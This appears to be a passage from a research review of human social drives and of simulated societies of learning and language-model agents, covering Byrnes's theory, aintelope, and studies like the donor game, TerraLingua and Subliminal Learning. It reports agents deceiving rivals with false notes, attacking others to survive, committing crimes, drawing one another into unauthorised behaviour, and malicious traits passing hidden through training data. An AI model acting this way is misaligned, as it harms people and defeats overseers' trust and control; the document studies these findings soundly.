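Suppose your neighbour and your boss are both friends (F = 0.5) and both look displeased (V = −1). If A is 0.2 for your neighbour and 0.8 for your boss, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.4, so your boss's displeasure bothers you more. If your boss were an enemy (F = −0.5), the same displeasure would produce a reward of +0.4. The formula leaves out some details, such as Byrnes's suggestion that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

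The circuit doesn't detect what the other person is thinking about. However, people who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you, and Byrnes believes that the circuit responds especially strongly at such moments. You therefore learn to want them to be pleased with you, as well as to want them to be happy in general. *Social drives 1* combines this distinction with the friend-or-enemy setting to give four streams of reward:

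| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with your enemies |

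Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to helping, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about and looking away can also bring relief. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward partly counteracts the temptation to look away, because people like to imagine that others would see them as compassionate.

Imagined approval may also explain how a person can resist the people around them. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's equation, the internal reward has no weight while a caregiver is present. But in Byrnes's theory, the thought of an absent friend's approval can produce a reward even when the people present approve of something else.

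In Byrnes's experience, people with a lot of sympathy often don't have a strong wish for approval, and vice versa, even though his theory attributes both to one circuit. He explains that if someone reacts weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact, the circuit will mostly activate when others are thinking about them, so they will learn to seek approval more than to feel compassion. He tentatively predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

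### Evidence and guesswork

Byrnes says that his confidence falls as his argument proceeds. The parts of the theory also differ in how much outside support they have:

| Part of the theory | Status |
|---|---|
| Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem control hunger and some social behaviour | Supported by experiments on rodents; less certain for human social behaviour |
| Animals have inborn detectors for their own species | Well supported, since nearly all animals have special behaviours towards their own kind; the exact circuits are uncertain |
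| The cortex starts without content | Disputed, although Byrnes is very confident |
| Predictors learn to trigger inborn reactions | Byrnes is very confident, but unsure of some anatomical details |
| Control of attention and learning lets the brain sense other people's feelings | Hypothesis |
| The "thinking of a conspecific" signal and the friend-or-enemy setting | Hypothesis; nobody has identified the neurons |
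| The four reward streams | Speculation based largely on everyday experience |

The grounding problem depends on how the dispute over the cortex is resolved. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists think the genome builds in some of the concepts that he believes people learn. If they are right, a fixed circuit could connect to those concepts directly. Shuvaev's experiments showed that a small genome can give a large network useful starting weights, so the limited size of the human genome doesn't by itself rule out inborn concepts. But an inborn concept of anger, for example, would still need a connection to learned knowledge about Rita and politics.

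Animal experiments show that other species also help flexibly, but not that Byrnes's circuit causes this behavior. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats would choose an arm of a maze to help another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed restrained rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes points out that a simpler instinct could explain such results. For example, rats might squeak in a certain way when happy and find that squeak rewarding. He has found no evidence on whether rats make similarly flexible efforts to harm rats they dislike.

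Much of the other evidence comes from introspection and family life, which makes the theory easy to adjust. Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone who makes an interaction feel important, admired or not. One of his examples is his nine-year-old, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. This example fits the old version of the theory almost as well as the new one.

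A reader of Byrnes's essay on Approval Reward objected more specifically that it can explain why people follow norms, and why they punish offenders once others admire them for it, but not how punishment began. At first, nobody would have expected to earn approval for it. This gap matters for simulations of norms, since Köster's and Vinitsky's agents punished others partly because the designers rewarded them for doing so.

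Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. In the first step, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy because Beth is making her evening worse, and she gets angry. Everyone learns from such scenes that anger shows what a person cares about. In the second step, Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty, so Carol gets angry at someone who lies. The reader found this plausible but noted that Byrnes still had to explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

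Experiments could test parts of the theory. Byrnes suggests finding the neurons that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and studying each destination as a possible location for the "thinking of a conspecific" signal. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help.

### Which drives an AI would get

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how to use the theory in a brain-like AGI. He would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The simplest way is to keep the friend-or-enemy setting positive, so that F in the formula above is never negative. He doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to bullies, because it can oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

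In Byrnes's theory, people recognise a feeling in others using predictors that learned from their own feelings, so an AI built without spite might be unable to recognise it this way. Byrnes suggests that the AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or some other method of recognising it.

To build in Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, programmers would first have to give the AI concepts of human emotions and connect them to its reward function. Byrnes considers three ways of doing this:

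- The AI could have human-like emotions and learn the concepts from its own experience.
- It could learn about emotions by watching people, for example in online videos, and programmers could then find the concepts inside its network and label them.
- Programmers could write the concepts by hand. Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because the AI would still have to learn how each emotion relates to everything else in the world.

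He leans towards labelling learned concepts but thinks it is hard to decide how long to keep updating the labels. They may eventually stop matching what the programmers intended if the updates continue, but may become outdated as the AI's understanding changes if the updates stop. Vinitsky and colleagues faced a similar choice about when to stop training their norm classifiers.

The AI would also have to use these concepts when it thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can already provide face and speech detectors to replace the inborn ones. Byrnes would probably add a small reward for paying attention to people, and he would tune the detectors to people rather than animals, reasoning that people would want the AI to treat animals well.

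Finally, the AI would need experiences that trigger the rewards. Watching videos could trigger Sympathy Reward, but not Approval Reward, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the AI. Approval Reward would require live conversations in which, for example, the AI pleased someone by solving a problem. Programmers could choose whose approval counted with a program that recognises particular people.

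This is only a design sketch for a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, and Byrnes expects that simply copying the two rewards could go wrong in many ways. Researchers could still test some of the theory's components in small simulated agents, as aintelope set out to do.

### Sixty instincts and a toy world

In June 2022, three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg began working on Byrnes's proposal to reverse-engineer human social instincts. They were a data scientist, a Python developer who had programmed games, and a software engineer who had been chief technology officer of a start-up. Their announcement that August, *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”* (2022), describes a toy world and a simple reinforcement learning agent built with PettingZoo, a Python framework for multi-agent environments. They kept the code private because of its potential impact.

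The team had also collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They first wanted to show that a fairly simple set of instincts could produce complex behaviour in a single agent, and to find out whether instincts made training much faster. After that, they planned to simulate groups and show that a few instincts could produce prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others). Ideally, the agents would act as if they had values such as altruism or honesty.

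Singh's and Wang's simulations had already achieved some of this, but their agents didn't have to solve the grounding problem. Agents that had to recognise a neighbour's need from its appearance or behaviour would have been a better test of Byrnes's theory. The team planned to add social cues, which could have led to such a test.

### Teaching simple concepts first

A simulation might solve the grounding problem through a chain of developmental windows, an idea raised in discussion of Byrnes's 2022 essay. Genes can't contain the concept "Rita won a trophy", but they might contain a detector for eyes or voices, which could help a baby learn the concept of an agent, a being that acts for itself. A later instinct could use that concept to teach the baby to tell members of its group from rivals. An instinct that responds to a rival's success could then apply to Rita and her trophy.

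Each link in the chain would have three parts. A trigger detects something in the surroundings, a response directs behaviour towards it, and an emotion acts as a reward that strengthens the association. For example, a gosling sees a large moving object, follows it and feels safe. According to this proposal, babies hardly focus their eyes for the first eight weeks, so the window for learning about eyes opens only after that. Babies smile at faces for a while, then start to cry at new ones when the window closes.

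The timing of imprinting is uncertain. One parent replied that his newborn was as happy with strangers as with his parents until about four months, although the baby could surely tell them apart before then. He suggested that babies, who can't wander off, don't need to imprint until they can reliably recognise a face despite changes in make-up or clothing.

In an artificial agent, a developmental window would be a period in which one predictor learns while the others stay fixed. A researcher could test the idea by training agents with the same instincts in different orders and comparing which concepts they acquired. The person who proposed the chain had mapped some of its links and planned to simulate them, but no results can be found.

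### From instincts to benchmarks

Aintelope's members continued to meet weekly and work unpaid until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began six months of funding for two of them, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas. In early 2023, the team discussed cultural learning and how to encode instincts, among other human-like features of AI. A simulation of human-like social learning would have to combine these two subjects, but aintelope has not published a design or experiment that does so.

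The team put much of their effort that year into the software. At a hackathon in April, they worked on bringing the code closer to Byrnes's framework, partly by specifying exactly what agents observe and separating the reward mechanism into modules. Later in the year, they experimented with faster learning and with agents that had several instincts, but their account of this work contains no measurements.

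*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) introduced a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing agents. The benchmarks cover themes from biology and economics that Pihlakas and Pyykkö argue safety research on reinforcement learning has neglected. The working paper lists them as independent researchers, not as members of aintelope.

One theme is homeostasis, which means keeping something within a healthy range, as the body does with its temperature. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that more reward is always better, so an agent that earns a point for every meal will keep eating. An agent could instead receive

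reward = −(x − x*)²

where x is its current energy and x* is the ideal level. If x* is 10, the agent gets −4 at an energy level of 8 and also −4 at 12, so it has a reason to stop eating. This is only a simple example of such a reward, not necessarily the one used in the benchmarks.

Another theme is balancing several objectives. Suppose an agent needs both food and water. If its reward is the sum of the two amounts, then 10 units of food with no water is as good as 5 units of each. If each additional unit adds less reward than the last, for instance because the reward is the sum of their square roots, the unbalanced supply is worth √10 + √0 ≈ 3.2 and the balanced one √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, so the agent should look after both needs.

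Diminishing returns also mean that an agent with plenty of food loses little by leaving some for a hungry neighbour. But it has no reason to leave any unless it cares about the neighbour's survival or benefits from it. Benchmarks can measure whether an agent shares resources, but a designer still has to give the agent a reason to share.

Pihlakas later moved from agents with instincts to language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested these models on biological and economic problems with simplified observations. In an account of the same research, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the models showed some of the runaway optimisation familiar from reinforcement learning. Models that should have balanced several goals, or stopped once they had enough, could end up maximising a single quantity. These findings are relevant to safety but don't test Byrnes's theory,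 because nobody had given the models social drives or a circuit for sensing how others feel.

The published work therefore covers only part of what aintelope announced in 2022:

| Goal in 2022 | What has been published |
|---|---|
| Show that simple instincts can produce complex behaviour in one agent | Descriptions of a toy world and a simple agent, but no measured result |
| Test whether instincts make training faster | Mention of experiments on faster learning, but no figures |
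| Extend the simulation to groups | Benchmarks by two members that include sharing resources |
| Produce prosocial behaviour with a few instincts | No result can be found |
| Produce behaviour consistent with altruism or honesty | No result can be found |

The team, a small group of volunteers, may have unpublished results, since the code was private. It may also have found that it needed better tests before it could tell whether an instinct worked. So far, aintelope has provided no evidence for or against the idea that a few instincts can make agents prosocial.

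### A closer test by other researchers

Yoshida and Man came closer to such a test in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Their agents must keep their energy within limits, and in some experiments one agent is trapped and depends on another for food. In a version where both can move, each has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that reduces its energy to −0.7. After an accident, an agent can't move until its partner feeds it, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1.

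Yoshida and Man compared agents that could only observe a partner's need with agents whose own internal state was also linked to it. They report that helping appears when the link is present. The comparison separates knowing about another's need from having a reason to act on it, which are easy to confuse. The result itself is not very surprising, because the link makes a partner's hunger the agent's own problem.

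In a further experiment, agents couldn't observe a partner's energy directly and had to infer it from an emotional display. Each agent first learned to infer its own internal state from its own display, then applied what it had learned to its partner. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that the brain learns to recognise feelings in itself and then uses the same predictors for other people. The method works only if both agents express the same state in the same way. Designers can ensure this in a simulation, but it might not hold between an AI and a person. The designers also built in the link between the agents' needs, and the experiment had no equivalent of the friend-or-enemy setting or of Approval Reward.

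## Cultural transmission among language-model agents

Yoshida and Man had to build a concern for a partner's hunger into their agents. An agent that runs on a large language model can already write about hunger, fairness and revenge when a simulation begins, because the model has trained on human text. Such agents quickly produce lifelike societies, but it is much harder to tell what they learned from one another and what they had already learned in training.

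In most of these simulations, the model's weights never change. At each step, a program sends the model a prompt describing the rules, the agent's surroundings and any messages from others, and the model replies with an action. Information from earlier steps carries over only if the next prompt repeats it. Culture therefore passes as text, in messages, memories, advice to newcomers, or notes that outlast their writers. Cook's agents also accumulated knowledge with fixed weights, but those weights came from training on the same kind of task and contained nothing about human life.

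Within a simulation, the habits that a model absorbs from text work like instincts, since the agent has them before it learns anything in its new world. This makes every result harder to interpret. If an agent in the tenth generation writes, "Share with those who share," it might be repeating a predecessor's advice, but it could just as well be drawing on the many discussions of reciprocity in its training text. In that case, it would have written the same thing in the first generation, or alone.

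One way to separate transmission from recall is to block the channel between agents and see what disappears. Another is to have agents pass on something arbitrary that human text can't supply, like the norms in NormGym or the direction of the circuit in GoalCycle3D. Few studies of language-model societies have used either method.

### Doubled gifts

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game, a standard test of generosity between strangers. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give any part of what it has to the other, who receives twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

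If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, each recipient holds 30 after the first round, and that amount doubles in each later round. By the end, half the agents hold 61,440 and the other half hold nothing, for an average of 30,720. But any single agent does better in the short run by keeping what it receives.

Generosity can pay if it earns a good reputation and others reward that reputation. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. In the simplest theory, a donor gives up c, the recipient gains b, and a donor knows a recipient's record with probability q. Helping only those with a good record then holds out against free-riders if

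qb > c

Since gifts double, b is 2c, so q must be above one half. Donors always see what share the recipient gave away in its last turn as donor, so the condition holds from the second round on.

Under the simple rule, an agent that refuses to give to a miser damages its own record. A better rule excuses such refusals, so donors also see how the recipient's previous partner behaved, and that partner's partner, up to three rounds back.

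Before play begins, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeats to it at every decision. After the last round, the richest six agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs for each of three models, and each run lasted ten generations. The table also includes a second version of the game, in which a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

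| Model | Average wealth over ten generations | Change in share given per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% | Higher wealth |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several rises and collapses | +1.23% | 14.29% | Much lower wealth |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

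Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The differences between the three are still evidence against the idea that any capable language model will develop human-like cooperation.

The Claude runs also differed from one another. First-generation agents gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity. That fits the numbers, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Claude agents also did better when they could punish, which is puzzling because they did so in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The threat alone may have helped, or the runs with punishment may have done better by chance.

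### From matching to raising

Two strategies that Vallinder and Hughes picked at random, one from Claude's first generation and one from its tenth, show what changed. The first-generation agent starts by giving 40%, then gives the average of the last three donations it can see, kept between 10% and 70%. If every agent follows this rule, donations stay at 40%.

The later agent opens with 62% and then gives

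0.76A + 0.19B + 0.05C + 19

where A is the percentage that the recipient gave last time, and B and C are the percentages from the two earlier links in the chain. The weights add up to 1, so an agent that sees three donations of 62% gives 81%. Donations then reach the strategy's ceiling of 89% one round later. A recipient that gave less than 24% gets a much smaller gift, though never nothing. The first rule only maintains whatever generosity it finds, while the second increases it and penalises misers.

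Length and complexity alone are weak evidence of progress. The later strategy also includes a random adjustment of up to two percentage points and an increase in the final 14% of rounds. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be, so the increase never takes effect. It resembles the useless steps that children copy from a demonstration, but nobody checked whether this agent copied it from a predecessor or made it up.

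When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain of information about earlier partners to a single step, cooperation among Claude agents increased less, and Gemini's modest gains vanished. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

### Advice, selection or habit

Cooperation could rise in this experiment through a bias in how newcomers rewrite the advice they read, which would have little to do with culture. If a model slightly favors generous wording, ten rounds of rewriting will make strategies more generous even if the advice comes from unsuccessful agents. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, and GPT-4o's newcomers less so. They acknowledge that they did not rule out such a bias, and that one model's training data may have included more about games of this kind than another's.

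A control without selection would help. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in a different experiment. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to work out sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every request. Each answer earned 100 units. When an agent went bankrupt, a newcomer replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt.

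In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
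|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for output | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy fell sharply in the second market, even though nothing there penalised it, because prompts that discouraged long answers also discouraged working things out. The agents could not have planned this, because they never learned the payment rules or their results and had no memory.

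The last row, which shows the condition without selection, is the most relevant to the donor game. Accuracy there rose by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market with fines. With only ten runs per condition, this drift was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is too large to ignore. Rewriting seems to make prompts more elaborate, and elaborate instructions improve arithmetic. If rewriting also makes strategies more generous, that could account for some of Claude's success as a donor. The later strategies would then reflect a tendency that the model had from the start and that repeated rewriting gradually brought out.

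No one seems to have directly repeated the donor game with newer models, but researchers have extended it. Vallinder and Hughes proposed letting recipients write reviews of donors, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) examines how gossip might support indirect reciprocity among self-interested agents. Classic models of reputation often assume a central monitor that keeps everyone's record. Without one, agents must spread and judge reports themselves, which introduces errors and lies that the donor game excludes.

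### Notes that outlast their writers

The donor game has fixed generations, and its program passes on the advice. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, leaves both to the agents. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. Each starts with 50 units of energy and loses one per step. Food restores energy, but in the standard version it is scarce and grows in patches. An agent dies when its energy runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest.

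An agent can use some of its energy to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality scores with small random changes. The scores cover traits such as honesty, openness and dominance, and the agent's prompt describes them. Agents can also give energy to neighbours, steal it and broadcast messages. According to the prompt, they have no set goal and may explore, cooperate, compete or fight as they like.

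At each step, every agent writes itself a short memory, which is lost when the agent dies. Agents can also create artefacts, named pieces of text that stay on the grid. Other agents that reach an artefact's square can read it, carry it off, rewrite it, give it away or destroy it. Since no agent lives beyond 100 steps, knowledge can last longer than that only if agents tell younger ones about it or write it down in an artefact.

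The agents wrote a great many notes, which at first were mostly greetings and lists of food. Later notes included survival guides that combined earlier guides, path markers that other agents used to navigate, and a scheme for sharing energy that began as a proposal between a few agents and became a written protocol. One agent left a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that it wanted to keep rivals away. Late in one run, notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub provoked a series of manifestos for freedom, followed by renewed threats.

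A language model can write a manifesto without learning from another agent, so these texts are weak evidence of cultural transmission, even though they make the simulation look like a small civilisation. A repeated arbitrary detail is better evidence. The first command told all agents to report to the square (0,6), which nothing in human text would suggest, and nine steps later a second note named the same square and added another. But one agent could have written both notes, in which case it was repeating itself rather than learning from another agent.

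### Measuring accumulation

A run can produce thousands of notes, so the researchers had two other language models, both versions of Claude, analyse them afterwards. These models rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written before it. They also inferred which earlier notes had influenced it, using what its writer had seen, remembered and reasoned at the time. The researchers linked each note to its inferred ancestors to form a family tree, and used the longest line of descent as a measure of accumulation. They counted only links to which the analysing model assigned at least 70% confidence.

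The study had eight conditions, with five runs each. In the most useful condition, agents could write notes, but no agent could see them afterwards. This stopped agents from passing on information through notes but left messages and memory in place.

| Condition | Average length of run, in steps | Notes per agent | Longest line of descent, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
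| Notes invisible | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No suggestions about what to do | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

Lines of descent were more than three times as long when agents could read the notes, even though populations without readable notes survived longer and so had more time to build long lines. The notes were also more complex when agents could read them, scoring 0.68 against 0.60 on a combined measure of vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability. This is the study's best evidence that something accumulated through writing.

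The figure of 51 deserves as much attention as the 175, because agents that couldn't see each other's notes couldn't build on them and so should have produced no long written lineages. Some links may have passed through messages, or through an agent's memory of its own notes. Others are probably mistakes. All the agents run on one model and tend to write alike, so an analysing model that sees two similar notes may infer that one derives from the other when they only share a source. Lineages of the same kind presumably occur in the other conditions too, so the difference between conditions is more informative than the length of any one lineage.

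Novelty is even harder to interpret. The first note in one run contained "Hello, I'm alive!" and scored 5 because there was nothing to compare it with. High scores are easier to get in short runs, which have fewer earlier notes. This may partly explain why about 1% of notes were highly novel in the short-lived populations with plentiful food, compared with 0.2% in the standard condition. The researchers conclude that novelty without long lineages is closer to noise than to culture.

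They also conclude that extra memory did not help culture develop, because populations that could see their last 20 steps died out sooner and wrote less. But these populations also had the longest line of descent of any, which suggests that whether memory helped depends on the measure. Explicitly encouraging agents to be creative was more clearly harmful. These agents wrote 9.62 notes each and neglected food and children, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

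Without readable notes, agents also split into about 17 communities per run, gave less away and stole more. They still developed norms, and the analysing models recorded more norms per community in this condition than in any other, so speech was enough to spread them. When notes were readable, about 41% of the agents in a writer's community read a given note, compared with 6% of outsiders. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of shared group memory, but it partly results from their method, because they identified communities from contacts that included exchanges of notes.

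*TerraLingua* comes closer than Cook's experiments to the open-ended culture that Morgan and Feldman describe, because no task defines a best possible note. But people had already invented all the agents' new kinds of note, from the wiki to the constitution. The agents passed particular guides and protocols to one another, but they probably did not need one another to think of writing guides.

### A kind elder and his followers

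An agent could also take its values from an admired individual. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, put seven followers and a role model called Elder Yuri into a simulated "Valley Tribe" for 30 days, with GPT-4o behind every agent. Followers could gather food, rest, form alliances, share, exploit resources or rob. Each evening they read a digest of the day's events, reflected on what Yuri had done, and revised a set of numbers that stood for their values. A follower's overall score was

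(alliance + sharing) − (exploitation + robbery)

which runs from −4 for the most selfish to +4 for the most cooperative. Some followers began with a selfish character, which their prompt described. The table shows how their average score changed between the first five days and the last five.

| Condition | First five days | Last five days |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri is kind and prospers | −0.16 | 0.88 |
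| Yuri is kind, but his kindness always fails | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Yuri prospers, but followers learn that they can't match him | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Followers do not reflect in the evening | −0.71 | −0.21 |

Liao and colleagues ran each condition three times. In the first, exploitation and robbery also fell by about 65%, so the change extended beyond the scores.

They argue that a need to belong can override an agent's initial character. The second row suggests a more ordinary explanation, since selfish followers hardly changed when kindness brought no benefit. In the first condition, Yuri's success was obvious because he started with 396 health points and the followers with 24. The followers may have learned that cooperation is beneficial and then described this as a change of values. When Yuri turned to robbery on day 15 of another experiment, scores fell in both groups. The followers with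 cooperative characters then recovered, while the selfish ones kept declining, as if each had returned to the character in its prompt.

Recall is a particular problem here because GPT-4o was trained on many stories in which a selfish person reforms under the influence of a wise elder, and the evening prompt encourages it to write another. The followers did respond to whether Yuri succeeded, so they were not repeating one fixed plot, but recall could still explain this because the training data also includes stories in which kindness fails. A more informative test would give Yuri a pointless habit, such as skipping food gathering every fifth day, and check whether followers adopted it.

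### Starvation, theft and single runs

Some striking behaviour in these worlds involves no transmission between agents. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. The prompt gave agents the rules, including that they would die at zero energy and could kill others to take their energy, but no instruction to survive.

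In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, the agent's task was to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o did so every time when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time.

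Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence to the two-agent test telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They interpret this as evidence that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct and not strategic play. Recall explains the result at least as well, because one sentence can change which kind of story the model is continuing. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, the number of attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

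The two researchers trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. It therefore counts as an instinct within the simulation, but one that comes from human culture. The behaviour also varies too much between models to support the general claim that language models have a survival instinct.

There is even less evidence for comparisons of whole societies. Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* describes the Emergence World runs of May 2026, in which the company Emergence AI left five groups of ten agents alone for just over two weeks. All the groups had the same rules against theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. Agents running on Grok 4.1 committed 183 crimes in four days and then all died. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed more than 680 crimes. GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two, but died within a week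 because they neglected their own survival. Claude agents committed none and all survived.

Each group apparently had one run, and the claims come from the company. In the donor game, five runs of a single model ranged from success to failure, so one run per model can't show which differences would recur.

The fifth group mixed models and committed 352 crimes. Claude agents took part in some of them, although they had been peaceful among themselves. The company calls this "normative drift", and it is the only hint of social influence in the results. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, but they may also have been retaliating against thieves or competing for scarcer energy, neither of which would require a change in their norms. Agents can influence one another outside such games. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test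 had drawn one another into unauthorised behaviour.

### When the lesson enters the weights

Agents with fixed weights lose what they have learned if a program deletes their notes and memories, but training can make a social lesson permanent. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) describes a way to collect such lessons from a simulated society. An agent drafts an answer to a sensitive question, its neighbours criticise the draft, and the agent revises it. Other language models rate the versions. The researchers then train a separate model on these records to prefer highly rated answers, avoid poorly rated ones and revise in response to criticism.

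The trained model scored higher on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness than models trained by several established methods, and it no longer needed neighbours to correct it. This resembles Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, which kept working for approval after its caregiver had left. However, the neighbours and judges were language models that already favoured certain kinds of answer, partly because of training on human feedback. The higher scores do not show whether discussion in the society refined these preferences or the society mainly copied them into another model.

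*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a form of transmission that recall can't explain. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained the student, another copy of the same original model, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such increase.

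Harmful traits passed in the same way. One teacher had learned to give malicious answers, and the researchers deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions in nearly 10% of cases, while the comparison students almost never did.

The numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. When the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change. Transmission also usually failed when teacher and student came from different original models. The effect depends on the shared starting weights, and a simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why. Let the student start from weights w and let the teacher have weights w + d, where the small change d is what made it love owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the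 student's by roughly Jd, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and usually brings it closer. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer applies.

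The student picks up a preference that nobody expressed in the data it learned from, so this is not cultural transmission in the usual sense. It can't have happened in the donor game or *TerraLingua*, where agents read one another's words but were not trained on them. It could happen when developers train a new model on text that a closely related older model wrote, and they would not find the preference by reading that text first.

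## Would such agents hold values that are safe for people?

If developers can't find a model's preference by reading its training text, they need another reason to trust the model. How an agent acquired its motives might provide one. Many people care about others because of their inborn drives and upbringing, so an artificial agent with similar drives and a similar upbringing might too.

### The argument from human beings

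Byrnes puts this argument as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well. If they can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

Some brains have good motives, so a learning system can have them. That doesn't make it likely that an AI with human-like drives would, since the same drives and upbringing also produce swindlers and tyrants. Byrnes accepts this. He wants to explain why adults differ so much in character, partly through differences in the strength of their innate drives. Programmers with such a theory could aim for particular traits, such as a sincere interest in the truth, rather than settle for those of an average person.

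Unlike human history, simulations let researchers change one drive, leave everything else the same and run many lives. Wang and colleagues did this by keeping the game and the learning method fixed and varying how the players' inborn rewards evolved. Cooperation appeared under some arrangements and failed under others. In the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on whether AIs would develop kindness, one commenter argues that experiments could now settle the question and points to aintelope's research plan. Aintelope has not published such an experiment, and agents in small simulated worlds are so much simpler than people that a result about their drives might not apply to people.

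### The same drives in a different life

Human social drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Byrnes warns in his notes that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI. Speed alone could matter, because to an AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person, a ten-second wait for an answer would seem to last nearly 17 minutes. Approval from live conversation would then be a very small part of the AI's experience, and its other rewards would have far more opportunity to shape what it wanted. Even for Singh's much simpler agents, the best reward depended on how an agent learned and how long it lived.

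Byrnes doesn't expect any AI to resemble people in every respect, so human behaviour alone can't establish that an AI would be safe. Programmers would have to work out how each drive combines with experience, and then choose drives to suit the life the AI will lead. In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural*, he calls exact copying of human drives almost certainly a very bad plan, but says that people who understood the drives could tailor them. This is a sensible reply, but it makes safety depend on a theory that nobody has yet.

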